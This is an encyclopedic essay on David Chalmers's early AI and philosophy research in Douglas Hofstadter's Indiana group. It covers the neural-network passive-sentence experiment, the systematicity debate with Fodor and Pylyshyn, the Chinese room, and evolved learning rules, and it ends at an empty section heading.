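# David Chalmers's early AI research in Douglas Hofstadter's group, 1989 to 1992

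## Chalmers at Indiana and the dispute over symbols and neural networks

David Chalmers is an Australian philosopher at New York University who named the "hard problem" of consciousness in a 1994 talk and a 1995 article. The problem is why the workings of a brain come with any experience at all. From 1989 to 1993, he was a graduate student at Indiana University and a research assistant at the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, the artificial intelligence group of Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Much of what Chalmers published in those years was AI research. He trained a neural network to turn active sentences into passive ones, used simulated evolution to find rules by which networks learn, and joined Hofstadter and Robert French in a critique of AI programs that start from descriptions their programmers wrote by hand.

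### From Oxford mathematics to Bloomington

Chalmers earned a degree in pure mathematics at Adelaide and went to Oxford in 1987 to continue in the subject. He was already thinking about consciousness. Chalmers (2009) recalls in *Mind and Consciousness* that as an undergraduate he had a "theory of abstractions", according to which consciousness is an abstraction and every abstraction has some degree of consciousness. When he presented it to the mathematics department, the question arose whether the number π is conscious, and his answer at the time was that it is, but asleep.

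In the What Is It Like to Be a Philosopher? interview *David Chalmers* (2016), Chalmers recounts that the mathematics at Oxford did not excite him and that he wrote two papers over the Christmas break to support an application to study philosophy. "Intelligent Behavior and Consciousness" is in effect an argument that zombies, creatures that work and behave just as people do but have no experience, are impossible. Because a zombie would still talk about its consciousness, Chalmers concluded that whatever makes people talk about consciousness must be closely tied to whatever makes them conscious, so that nothing could have one without the other. If something could, he thought, the mind-body problem would have no solution, because people and zombies would argue about it forever with no way to settle it. "Mind, Pattern, and Information" sketched a theory of consciousness as the information that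 a pattern carries. Both papers precede all of his AI research, so his interest in consciousness cannot have grown out of that research.

Oxford's philosophers accepted Chalmers, but he hesitated because philosophy there seemed to him to have little contact with science. He had also sent the two papers to Hofstadter, whose *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had read at about 13 and still ranks as the book that influenced him most. Hofstadter liked the papers, warned him that many promising minds had gone "down the drain" into philosophy, and in mid-1988 suggested that he join the group then forming in Bloomington, Indiana. Chalmers visited, liked the people, and started at the beginning of 1989, enrolling at first in computer science.

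### The group and the disagreement with Hofstadter

The group worked in a big house off campus, where most of the graduate students spent all day and much of the night. Chalmers was the only philosopher among computer scientists and a few psychologists. He remembers French, Melanie Mitchell, Liane Gabora, Jim Marshall and Gary McGraw in particular, along with weekly lab meetings and workshops on subjects from humour to sexism. According to MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023), they spent their breaks debating whether machines might one day have minds. In WashU's *Q&A*, an interview ahead of a talk at Washington University, Chalmers calls the AI systems of the time very primitive and repeats a joke from those years that a year of work in AI was enough to make anyone believe in God.

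Chalmers says he spent a lot of time programming neural networks because he hoped to approach consciousness through AI. After about a year he decided that only philosophy would let him work on the subject as he wanted, and he changed programmes. In 2009 he described smaller topics in the foundations of cognitive science as "interesting diversions" compared with the problem of consciousness. He did not name his AI papers, but the description seems to cover some of them. His first job was a postdoctoral post at Washington University, which the philosopher Andy Clark offered him mainly, Chalmers says, because of his work on neural networks.

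Hofstadter was Chalmers's main adviser but had little to do with his dissertation, which was on consciousness. Chalmers told *What Is It Like to Be a Philosopher?* that Hofstadter found it "a bit foreign", partly because of its jargon and partly because of its view that consciousness does not reduce to anything physical. Chalmers was a materialist when he arrived at Indiana, but while there he came to think that commitments he already held ruled materialism out.

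Hofstadter's own theory rests on the "strange loop", a system that comes to refer to itself. Gödel showed that a formal system of arithmetic can do this by containing statements about itself. In Hofstadter's theory, the "I" is such a loop in the brain, and consciousness as people usually conceive of it is an illusion. Horgan reports in *The Cognitive Scientist*, a profile of Hofstadter, that Chalmers never took this for a solution to the hard problem. Chalmers gives his general argument in Lovett's *Interview with David Chalmers*, from his years at the University of Arizona: one can explain everything a brain does, including learning and language, and still have to ask why subjective experience accompanies it. Hofstadter does not think this question remains. As late as June 2025, the month Chalmers presented him with an award in New York, he told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops,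 Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that the strange loop explains "quite clearly" what "I" and consciousness are.

Hofstadter and Chalmers hold similar views on machine consciousness. Hofstadter suspected from his youth that self-reference might make a computer self-conscious, and Chalmers argued in a chapter of *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the book that grew out of his dissertation, that artificial consciousness is possible. Chalmers told Lovett that Hofstadter was "certainly the greatest influence on my thinking" and that their views of the mind had turned out "pretty different".

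### The papers in order

Publication dates don't always show when the work was done. In 1990 Chalmers wrote both the paper on the evolution experiment, which was published that year, and the critique with French and Hofstadter, which was published in 1992. The dates of writing below come from Chalmers's web page *all papers by date of writing* and the 2016 interview, and the publication dates come from his *Curriculum Vitae*.

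| Written | Paper | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | "Intelligent Behavior and Consciousness"; "Mind, Pattern, and Information" | Only on his website |
| 1989 | "Syntactic Transformations on Distributed Representations" | 1990, *Connection Science* |
| 1990 | "Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong: The Simplest Refutation" | 1990, proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society |
| 1990 | "The Evolution of Learning: An Experiment in Genetic Connectionism" | 1990, proceedings of a summer school on connectionist models |
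| 1990 | "High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy", with French and Hofstadter | 1992, *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* |
| 1990 | "Consciousness and Cognition" | Only on his website |
| 1991 | "Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room" | 1992, in a collection on symbolic and connectionist models |
| 1992 | "Connectionism and Compositionality: Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong" | 1993, *Philosophical Psychology* |

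The last paper reworks the "simplest refutation" of 1990, and Chalmers recommends the later version as better on his page of *papers on AI and computation*. He kept writing on consciousness throughout this period.

### How a neural network computes and learns

Connectionism, the approach behind most of these papers, models thinking with networks of simple connected units, which learn by changing the strengths of their connections. Suppose one unit has to tell birds from other animals. Three input units feed it, for feathers, fur and egg-laying, and each has the value 1 if the animal has the feature and 0 if it does not. The connections start with strengths, or weights, of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. A robin has feathers and lays eggs but has no fur, so the output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, while the right answer is 1.

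To learn, the network corrects its weights a little after each example. A standard recipe is the delta rule, which changes each weight in proportion to its input and to the error of the output:

change in weight = learning rate × (correct output − actual output) × input

With a learning rate of 0.25, the error of 0.4 adds 0.25 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.1 to the weights for feathers and for eggs. The weight for fur doesn't change, because its input was 0. Given the robin again, the unit now produces 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. For a dog, which has only the fur, the unit produces 0.5 when the answer should be 0, so the same rule cuts the fur weight from 0.5 to 0.375. After enough examples, the knowledge that birds have feathers is in the weights, without anyone having to write it down. Working networks usually have further "hidden" layers of units between input and output, and a method called backpropagation calculates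 how much each connection in those layers contributed to the error.

In the bird example, every input unit stands for one nameable thing, which connectionists call a localist representation. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for something as a whole, and no single unit has a meaning of its own. John might be the pattern 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 over four units, and Mary the pattern 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.9 over the same four. Similar things can have similar patterns, so what the network learns about one carries over to the others without further training. In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) takes connectionism's deepest philosophical commitment to be its rejection of the atomic symbol as the bearer of meaning.

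A classical, or symbolic, model is built on such symbols. It stores "John loves Mary" as an expression with separate symbols for John, for loving and for Mary, each in its place. Rules operate on the form of the expression. A rule that reduces "A and B" to "A" works on sentences the program has not processed before, because it only has to find the piece to the left of the "and". A network with distributed representations does not store "A" as a separate piece that such a rule could find.

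### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

By the late 1980s, neural networks had done well on a range of mental phenomena that had resisted classical models. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a critique that, in Chalmers's words, "threw a scare into the field, at least for a moment". They wrote that both classicists and connectionists believe the mind has representations. Only the classicists hold that these have parts and a grammar, so that people think in a "language of thought".

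Their argument starts from the systematicity of thought, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This is not trivial, since a tourist who has memorised a phrasebook may be able to say one sentence but not its reverse, whereas a speaker of the language can always say both.

Explicit parts explain why a mind that can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. If the first thought consists of three symbols in a certain arrangement, the mind already has the symbols and the means of arranging them that the second requires. The same assumption accounts for the content of a complex representation, which depends on the contents of its parts and on how they fit together. Philosophers call this compositionality. *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, a later discussion of the argument, gives the example that the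 content of "Mary loves John" depends on the content of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor".

Suppose a localist network has one unit for John, one for loving and one for the girl. It activates all three to represent that John loves the girl, and the same three to represent that the girl loves John, so it can't distinguish the two thoughts. A separate unit for each whole thought would distinguish them, but nothing would connect the two new units, and an engineer could just as easily build a network with only one of them. A network with both might happen to be systematic, but that would not explain why minds always are.

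Fodor and Pylyshyn held that distributing a representation over many units "in no way implies constituent structure". They argued that a pattern over a cluster of units can lack internal structure just as the single unit it replaces does.

They did not deny that some network could be systematic. Connectionist networks can imitate a Turing machine, the abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, at least if the tape is finite, and a Turing machine can run any classical program. In such a network, though, the symbols explain the thinking, and the units matter to psychology about as much as transistors matter to an explanation of how a spreadsheet works. *Systematicity redux*, a later article on the dispute, summarizes the resulting dilemma: a network that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of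 thought is no alternative to the classical theory.

One objection is that people think less systematically than the argument requires. The argument is more vulnerable where it moves from claiming that explicit parts explain systematicity to claiming that nothing else could. Chalmers notes that some commentators take the argument to cover every non-classical system, with the premise that a system can have compositional meanings only if its representations literally contain their parts. On that reading, the argument depends almost entirely on the premise, and a network that handled sentence structure without explicit parts would be evidence against it. Chalmers reads the argument more narrowly, as a claim about networks, and thinks it fails when it moves from single units to distributed patterns. His sentence experiment is relevant to both readings.

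Hofstadter's group stood somewhat apart from both classical AI and connectionism. Its members believed that concepts are fluid, slipping into neighbouring ones as a situation demands, and that a mind builds its description of a situation while thinking about it. They therefore objected to the rigid, ready-made symbols of much classical AI. But programs such as Copycat, which solves analogy puzzles made of letter strings, also differed from connectionist systems, because they used explicit concepts and many small competing processes instead of a trained neural network.

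## Turning active sentences into passive ones inside a neural network

In "Syntactic Transformations on Distributed Representations", his 1990 article in *Connection Science*, Chalmers tested whether a neural network could turn "John loves Michael" into "Michael is loved by John" without taking the sentence apart. The task bears on the dispute with Fodor and Pylyshyn because "Michael loves John" has the same words but a different passive, so a network that gets both right must somehow use the structure of the sentence. Chalmers chose passives only as a clear example of an operation that depends on structure, and he didn't claim that people form them this way.

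### How the two networks worked

The vocabulary had five names, five verbs, "is", "by" and an empty filler called nil. With five choices each for subject, verb and object, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones.

Each word began as a fixed localist code over 13 units. To combine the words, Chalmers used RAAM (Recursive Auto-Associative Memory), a network that the computer scientist Jordan Pollack had designed to compress a tree of symbols into one fixed-length pattern. It had 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units. The codes for "John", "loves" and "Michael" together fill the 39 inputs, and backpropagation adjusts the weights until the network reproduces all 39 values at the output. Because everything must pass through the hidden units, their 13 values then contain enough information to rebuild all three words. These values are the distributed representation of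 the sentence. The input half of the trained network works as an encoder and the output half as a decoder.

"Michael is loved by John" has too many words for RAAM's three slots, so RAAM encodes it in stages. It compresses "is", "loved" and nil into one pattern, and "by", "John" and nil into another. Then it compresses "Michael" and these two patterns into a final one. RAAM can take its own results as input because a compressed pattern is the same length as a word code. The decoder reverses the stages to get the words back.

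A second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, did the transformation. Chalmers gave it RAAM's pattern for "John loves Michael" and trained it to produce RAAM's pattern for "Michael is loved by John". It never received separate codes for John, loving or Michael. He ran the output through RAAM's decoder only afterwards, to see which sentence it encoded. This kind of operation is holistic, meaning that it works on a whole distributed representation without extracting its parts.

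### The results

Chalmers first tested RAAM by itself on 80 sentences not used in training. It encoded and correctly decoded 67 of them, or 84 percent. The transformation network then got 26 of 40 new pairs right, or 65 percent. That is far above chance, since random guessing among 125 passives would usually get none right.

Chalmers blamed RAAM's decoding for most of the 14 errors. RAAM had already failed on 13 of 80 new sentences with no transformation involved, so the decoder could produce a wrong word even when the second network's output pattern was good. A rough calculation supports him. If RAAM reproduces 84 percent of new sentences correctly and its failures are independent, it would reproduce both unfamiliar sentences in a new pair about 70 percent of the time, or for 28 of 40 pairs.

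To remove this source of error, he trained RAAM on all 250 sentences until it could recover every one. He picked 75 active sentences at random, trained the transformation network on them and their passives, and kept the other 50 pairs for the test. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive. The reverse transformation, from passive to active, was also correct in all 50 cases.

Chalmers concluded that the network was responding to sentence structure, because if it had only memorised 75 separate pairs, it should have done no better than chance on the rest. This seems right, but the perfect score applies only to the transformation network, since RAAM had already been trained on the 50 test sentences. When sentences were new to the whole system, it got 26 out of 40 right. Chalmers did not offer a model of how people learn. As he pointed out, people can form a passive without first hearing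 more than half of all possible sentences.

### The charge of mere implementation

In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that a representation can support operations on structure only if it contains explicit tokens of its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. RAAM's decoder recovers the parts. Chalmers thought this a correct but uninteresting reply, because a network that always unpacks a sentence before working on it is in effect running a classical program.

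Chalmers thought his own network was a better answer to Fodor and McLaughlin. A classical rule for passives has to pick out "John" and "Michael", swap them, and add "is" and "by", whereas the transformation network converts one pattern directly into another. He therefore took it as a direct counterexample to their argument, and as evidence that a network can process structure without implementing a classical algorithm.

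He also thought the charge would do little harm even if true. He imagined two behaviourists, Fido and Pavlovian, telling the first cognitive psychologists that they must either ignore conditioning or accept it and so merely implement behaviourism. Their mistake is to treat conditioning as the whole of the mind. Similarly, networks might handle sentence structure classically and still give a new account of perception, memory and categorisation.

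### An argument that proves too much

Chalmers also had an objection that doesn't depend on any experiment. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend their case against localist networks to distributed ones, and every network is one or the other. If their argument works, no network can have compositional meanings, not even one that implements a classical program. But everyone in the dispute agrees that such a network can have them.

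In Chalmers's notation, C is the set of all networks, L the localist ones, IMP the ones that implement classical systems, and FP the ones without compositional meanings. Fodor and Pylyshyn want to show that FP = C − IMP, but their argument as it stands implies that FP = C, which is false. They have established only that FP includes L and excludes IMP, which leaves open the question of networks in neither L nor IMP. Chalmers compares them to a scientist who proves that life can't arise on any planet and, when someone mentions the Earth, says she has proved it for all the others.

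Chalmers thinks the argument does not extend from localist to distributed networks, because representations need not stay in one place. A localist network ties John to one unit, but a Turing machine can write the symbol for John on different squares of its tape, and its place there shows its role. Distributed representations can vary too. In RAAM, what "John" contributes to the pattern depends on its position in the tree. In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990), the earlier and sharper conference version, Chalmers imagines a classicist who protests that implementations are different because their symbols exist above the level of the node. Chalmers replies: "Congratulations! You have just discovered the power of distributed representation."

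The best classicist reply is that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what explains systematicity, not whether a network could have it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store them as a list and behave perfectly. But if every mind that speaks the language has all four, the list doesn't explain why none has only three, while an analysis into a, b and R does. On this reading, a network that implements a classical system doesn't count against the classicist view, because its classical organisation explains why it is systematic.

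Fodor and McLaughlin had pressed the same point against connectionists, arguing that one can wire a network to represent aRb only if it also represents bRa, but can just as easily wire it so that aRb goes with something unrelated. Chalmers called this a red herring. A brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody concludes from this that human systematicity is an accident. The relevant question is whether the system would still have become systematic if it had developed in a different environment. A full connectionist theory would therefore have to identify the property that makes networks systematic and explain why development reliably produces it. He admitted that connectionists had only identified the property.

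That admission leaves a good part of the classicist's argument intact. The experiment shows that a network can treat sentences systematically without explicit parts, but it doesn't explain why all human minds treat them systematically. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* likewise accepts that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but maintains that their conclusion still holds despite the counterexamples, including Chalmers's.

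Classical theories may have the same gap. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that a Turing machine whose alphabet contains John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears is not guaranteed to be able to produce every combination of those symbols. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that one can build an unsystematic symbolic system, but only by adding a rule that blocks some combinations. They say that symbolic systems, unlike networks, are systematic by default. The remaining disagreement is over whether such a default is enough to explain systematicity.

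### What the experiment left untested

In 1994 Robert Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, examined how much the test sentences for six connectionist models, including those of Chalmers and Pollack, differed from their training sentences. A network is weakly systematic if it can handle new sentences after training on every word in every position. It is strongly systematic if it can also handle a word in a position where that word never appeared in training. Hadley found no clear case of strong systematicity among the six.

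Hadley was right about Chalmers's network. Each name is the subject of 25 of the 125 active sentences and the object of 25, so a random selection of 75 will contain, on average, 15 sentences with John as subject and 15 with John as object. The network therefore had practically no chance to show that it could handle John as an object after seeing him only as a subject, which is the ability that "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are supposed to illustrate. Hadley's levels are still in use. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) applies them to how varied a model's training examples must be before it generalises.

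Imre Balogh raised a different doubt in a 1994 thesis, which analysed the patterns inside RAAM and questioned whether they are truly distributed. The reply to the charge of implementation depends on their being distributed. If a few of the 13 units carried the subject and a few others the object, the second network might only be moving parts from one place to another, as a classical rule does, and its outputs would still be correct.

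The task was also tiny, with ten names and verbs, one active form, one passive form, and no clauses inside other clauses. The result left open whether 13 units, or 1,300, could do the same for a real vocabulary.

Chalmers had fixed the encodings before he trained the transformation, so RAAM could not adapt them to the task. Lonnie Chrisman extended the method by training the encodings and the task together, and applied it to translation between languages. Later experiments with other codes for the words reached 100 percent generalisation. This fits Chalmers's view that the early errors came from the encoding and not from the idea of a holistic operation. The result would answer Hadley's objection only if the words also appeared in new positions.

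### Systematicity in recent networks

Language models have made the old question practical, because they handle all kinds of sentences even though they are neural networks without built-in symbols for John or loving. Recent authors still disagree about what this proves, partly because they measure different things. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations and notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations.

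*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) finds more positive behavioural evidence for compositionality in large language models than in traditional networks. It adds that people apply rules to new combinations imperfectly, so a network that makes human-like mistakes may be a better model of the mind than a flawless symbolic program. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), by contrast, denies that neural networks have human-like systematic compositionality.

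In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni announced in *Nature* that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The network was given a few examples from an invented language, in which some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times", and then had to interpret a new string. In the most detailed recent test, Goodale and Mascarenhas tried the version reported as perfectly systematic on 100 random strings from the same language, varying which word meant which colour. It was always right on 51 strings, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one type of string, its accuracy was 62 percent when it had to generalise to green and 16 percent when it had to generalise to yellow. Its training had included only operations that produced between two and eight discs, and it could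 not learn operations that produced one disc or nine.

These failures look like the ones Hadley warned about. The network does well near its training examples but can fail on inputs that differ only slightly from them. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better on the new strings, but they did not test people. Their result also doesn't measure how well current language models do. Lake and Baroni tried GPT-4, a 2023 model, and it got 58 percent on their task, but much stronger models have since replaced it. Even a model that never failed would leave the question of explanation open, as Chalmers's score of 50 out of 50 did.

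### Patterns, symbols and Searle's Chinese room

Chalmers soon used the experiment in an argument about meaning. The philosopher John Searle had imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters so well that people outside think the answers come from a Chinese speaker. The person still does not understand Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running the same program would not either. He later condensed the argument into the principle that syntax (the rules for handling symbols) is not sufficient for semantics (their meaning).

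Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, replies that this threatens symbolic AI much more than connectionism. In a symbolic program, the rules manipulate the same items that carry meaning. A token labelled ELEPHANT could as well be labelled APPLE, because nothing inside it connects it with elephants. In a distributed network, the rules apply to units and connections, which nobody takes to mean anything, while patterns over many units carry the meaning. Computation therefore takes place at a lower level than representation, which Chalmers considers the defining difference between the two approaches. His Indiana colleagues Blank, Meeden and Marshall (1991), in *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum*, doubted that either approach had a single defining property.

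He then narrows Searle's principle to say that syntax at one level is not sufficient for meaning at that same level. Something like this restriction seems necessary, since neurons follow physical laws without regard to meaning and people still understand things. Chalmers made a similar point in a Usenet post from Indiana, writing that connectionism doesn't remove semantics but "just remains silent about the level at which the semantics might lie".

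Here Chalmers cites the sentence experiment, along with work by Pollack and by Blank and colleagues, as evidence that networks can match the compositional systematicity of symbolic models. He adds that networks reflect other similarities of meaning.

Chalmers himself saw a weak point in the argument. A symbolic token might get its meaning from its relations to all the other tokens, in which case its lack of internal structure would not matter. He called this the most promising symbolic reply. The argument also has a further gap, because a pattern can resemble other patterns in all the right ways without clearly meaning anything to the system. Chalmers now says on his page of *papers on AI and computation* that he no longer thinks the paper is very good, though its analysis of symbolic and subsymbolic computation may be worthwhile.

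### Computation as causal organisation

Chalmers repeats this analysis in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he wrote in 1993 and published almost unchanged in 2012. He again says that computation in connectionist systems happens at a lower level than representation, but he cites neither the sentence experiment nor the Chinese room paper, so the connection to the experiment is the reader's inference.

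Chalmers had used this argument to defend one kind of AI against Searle. He now uses it to show that AI needs no commitment to symbols, and his defence covers every kind of program. A program is only syntax, he says, but a running program is a physical system in which states cause other states, and a mind could depend on that causation.

For a physical system to run a given computation, Chalmers requires that its causal structure mirror the computation's formal structure. If state A leads to state B in the program, the system must be built so that it would go into B whenever it was in A. The same must hold for every state the system could be in, not just those that happen to occur. A computation with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, imposes at least 10^1000 such conditions. Searle had claimed that under a suitable interpretation his wall was running the word processor WordStar,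 but there is no reason to think that a wall meets these conditions.

Chalmers then argues that mental properties depend only on this causal pattern, unlike digestion, since metal parts that interacted in the same pattern would not break down food. For conscious experience, he imagines a silicon circuit that does exactly the same work as a circuit of neurons in a person's brain, with a switch between the two. Suppose the neurons produced an experience of red and the silicon produced an experience of blue. Flipping the switch would make the experience jump back and forth, but the person could not notice, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals from either circuit. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the material makes no difference. The argument depends on his assumption that noticing is a matter of causal role, so someone who rejects that assumption can resist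 the conclusion.

### Finding propositions in a network

The sentence experiment raised the question of how a pattern over many units can represent who does what to whom. The same question comes up in Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is about ways to discover what an AI system believes and wants by examining its internal workings. The paper's main proposal is "thought logging", which means keeping a running list of the system's goals and judgements, with probabilities where they apply.

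Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough for this purpose. Chalmers notes that if a system is representing both "kill" and "humans", the thought could be "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar complaint about localist networks.

Chalmers discusses a method by Feng and colleagues, who train small classifiers, called probes, on a language model's activity. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country, so that together they can produce a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy." Chalmers considers the method suggestive but still highly regimented. He also says that a system needs no language of thought to have beliefs and desires, and that connectionist systems can have them. This agrees with his earlier argument against Fodor and Pylyshyn, but he doesn't say that his earlier work influenced the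 paper, which cites nothing he wrote from 1990 to 1993.

Unlike his transformation network, the probes extract the parts of a proposition for a human observer, and the model itself may not use the parts they extract. Chalmers therefore gives more weight to experiments that change a model's activity and observe the effect. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a network that plays the board game Othello. When they altered its activity so that a black piece became white in its internal representation of the board, its moves changed to suit the white piece.

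## Evolving a rule for learning

Chalmers trained his sentence networks with backpropagation, which other researchers had designed. In his next experiment, he tested whether a learning method could evolve. Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, started with random rules for changing a network's weights, and these rules taught networks very little. After 1,000 generations of simulated evolution, the best rules enabled small networks to learn most of the simple tasks he gave them. Some of these rules were versions of the delta rule, which engineers had developed by 1960.

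Chalmers used a genetic algorithm, a search method that John Holland developed in the 1970s and modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, coded as strings of bits. It copies the better candidates more often, then swaps stretches of bits between the copies and randomly mutates some bits.

Researchers had already used genetic algorithms to evolve neural networks' weights or layouts. Richard Belew and colleagues evolved the starting weights of networks that then learned by a standard method, and found that evolution and learning helped each other. In all this work, the experimenters chose the learning method in advance. Chalmers instead fixed the layout, set the starting weights at random, and evolved only the rule for changing them. Yoshua and Samy Bengio wrote a technical report on a similar idea, "Learning a synaptic learning rule," in the same year.

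### Coding a rule in 35 bits

Chalmers allowed only rules that use information available at the connection itself. This consists of the activity of the input unit (a), the activity of the output unit (o), the correct output (t) and the current weight (w). A rule can use each of these four numbers alone and each of the six products of two different ones, which makes ten terms:

change in w = k₀ × (k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot)

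The same formula applies to every connection. Each of the coefficients k₁ to k₁₀ is 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4 and uses three bits of the genome, one for the sign and two for the size. The scale factor k₀, which determines how large the steps are, uses five bits and is either 0 or a positive or negative power of two from 1/256 to 64 in size. The genome therefore has 5 + 10 × 3 = 35 bits.

Chalmers gives this genome as an example:

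11011 000 000 000 000 000 000 000 010 110 000

The first bit, 1, means plus. The next four, 1011, are the binary number 11, which stands for a size of 2^(11−9) = 4, so k₀ is 4. The seven groups of 000 set k₁ to k₇ to zero. In the group 010, the 0 means minus and the binary number 10, or two, stands for a size of 2^(2−1) = 2, so k₈ is −2. By the same steps k₉ is +2, and k₁₀ is zero. What remains is the delta rule with a learning rate of 8:

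change in w = 4 × (−2ao + 2at) = 8a(t − o)

If an input unit is on (a = 1) and the output is 0.6 when it should be 1, the weight grows by 8 × 1 × (1 − 0.6) = 3.2. Such a large step suits Chalmers's output units because they squeeze the sum of their inputs into the range from 0 to 1, and only large weights bring the result close to either end. It would be far too large for a unit that simply adds up its inputs. Chalmers capped the weights at 20.

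### Forty genomes over 1,000 generations

Each run began with 40 random genomes. To score a genome, the program created a new network with random weights between −1 and 1 for each of 20 tasks. It went through each task's examples ten times, applying the genome's rule after each one. It then measured the network's average error on the same examples. A perfect network scored 100 percent and guessing scored about 50. The genome's fitness was its average score over the 20 tasks.

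The tasks used networks with two to seven input units and one output unit. In one task, the network had to indicate whether the fifth input was on, and in another it had to recognise a single pattern. Chalmers chose only tasks that a network without hidden units can learn. In these tasks, a single weighted sum of the inputs can separate the patterns that require an output of 1 from those that require a 0.

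The program copied genomes into each new generation in proportion to their fitness. Eighty percent of the new population then swapped a random stretch of bits with a partner, and each bit had a 1 percent chance of flipping. The program always kept a copy of the best genome from the previous generation. Because the random starting weights made scores vary, it averaged a rule's fitness over the rule's first 15 appearances.

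### The rules that evolved

In the first generation, every genome scored between 40 and 60 percent. The best rules at the end of ten runs scored between 79.2 and 98.3 percent, with an average of 92.3. Two of the ten runs ended with the delta rule and two more with close variants of it:

| Change in weight | Description | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 8(a − 0.5)(t − o) | Variant | 98.3% |
| 4a(t − o) | Delta rule | 98.0% |
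| 4(a − 0.25)(t − o) | Variant | 97.6% |
| a(t − o) | Delta rule with smaller steps | 89.6% |

The two versions of the delta rule differ only in step size, which made a difference of more than eight points when a network had just ten passes to learn. Unlike the delta rule, the variants also change the weights of inputs that are off, moving them in the opposite direction from the weights of inputs that are on. The top variant's lead of 0.3 points is probably too small to mean anything.

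Chalmers estimated that about 20 percent of all runs with similar settings found the delta rule. This was probably not just luck. There are 2^35 possible genomes, or about 34 billion, and about 23,000 of them code for some version of the delta rule. A run tests at most 40,000 genomes. By a rough calculation, a run that picked them at random would find the delta rule less than 3 percent of the time.

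### One task or many

To test whether the evolved rules would work on new tasks, Chalmers made 30 tasks and withheld ten from each run. The final rules averaged 91.9 percent on the withheld tasks, compared with 92.3 percent on the tasks they had evolved with.

Chalmers then varied the number of tasks used to evolve the rules. Rules that evolved on a single task scored 89.7 percent on that task but only 53 percent on others, barely better than guessing. Performance on new tasks rose as he added more tasks to the evolution, and with about ten it nearly matched performance on the tasks used in evolution, which stayed near 90 percent throughout. He had expected a single task to be easier, and suggested that it also offers more ways to do fairly well, so evolution gets stuck on one of them. The rules are general only within limits, because all 30 tasks were small and suited to the same simple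 kind of network.

Chalmers related the result to the old dispute between nativists, who think much of the mind is inborn, and empiricists, who think it comes from experience. In a constant environment, evolution can build in a specific ability. A learning rule evolved on one task works like a plan for developing such an ability. The network starts without the ability but develops it through the kinds of experience that were present during evolution. In a varied environment, evolution favours a general ability to learn.

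He offered this moral "strewn with caveats". The most important is that his genomes contained nothing about a network's initial structure, whereas animal genomes seem to contain a great deal, so inborn knowledge in the form of useful starting weights could not evolve in his experiment.

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) kept the learning method fixed and evolved the networks' starting weights, which Chalmers had not done. After 4,000 generations, their networks needed 148 passes to learn a classification task, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. The journal *eLife* called the evidence incomplete, and one reviewer wanted the networks to evolve on many tasks, as Chalmers's rules had, instead of just one. The paper does not cite Chalmers.

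### Emergence over levels and over time

Chalmers also had a philosophical reason for combining evolution with neural networks. In a network, many simple operations together produce complex behaviour at a higher level. He called this synchronic emergence, or emergence over levels, because both levels exist at the same time. Evolution shows diachronic emergence, or emergence over time, in which simple systems gradually become more complex.

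A system can emerge over time and still be a symbolic program. Holland's classifier systems, the best-known application of genetic algorithms at the time, are an example. They evolve sets of explicit rules, and each piece of the genome codes directly for a feature to detect or an action to take.

To get both kinds of emergence, Chalmers proposed loosening the connection between genome and behaviour. A genome could code for low-level operations, or for a process of development, and the behaviour would arise from these. Human DNA is similarly indirect. Indirect coding would also make the search more open-ended, since the designer would not have to imagine the possible behaviours in advance. Chalmers thought the combination offered "automated creativity in the design of adaptive systems".

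Only part of what Chalmers's experiment produces arises indirectly. The genome contains nothing about any particular task, so a trained network's abilities come from the learning rule and the examples. But the rule itself can be read directly from the genome's bits, and Chalmers had chosen its general form.

### The problem of coding

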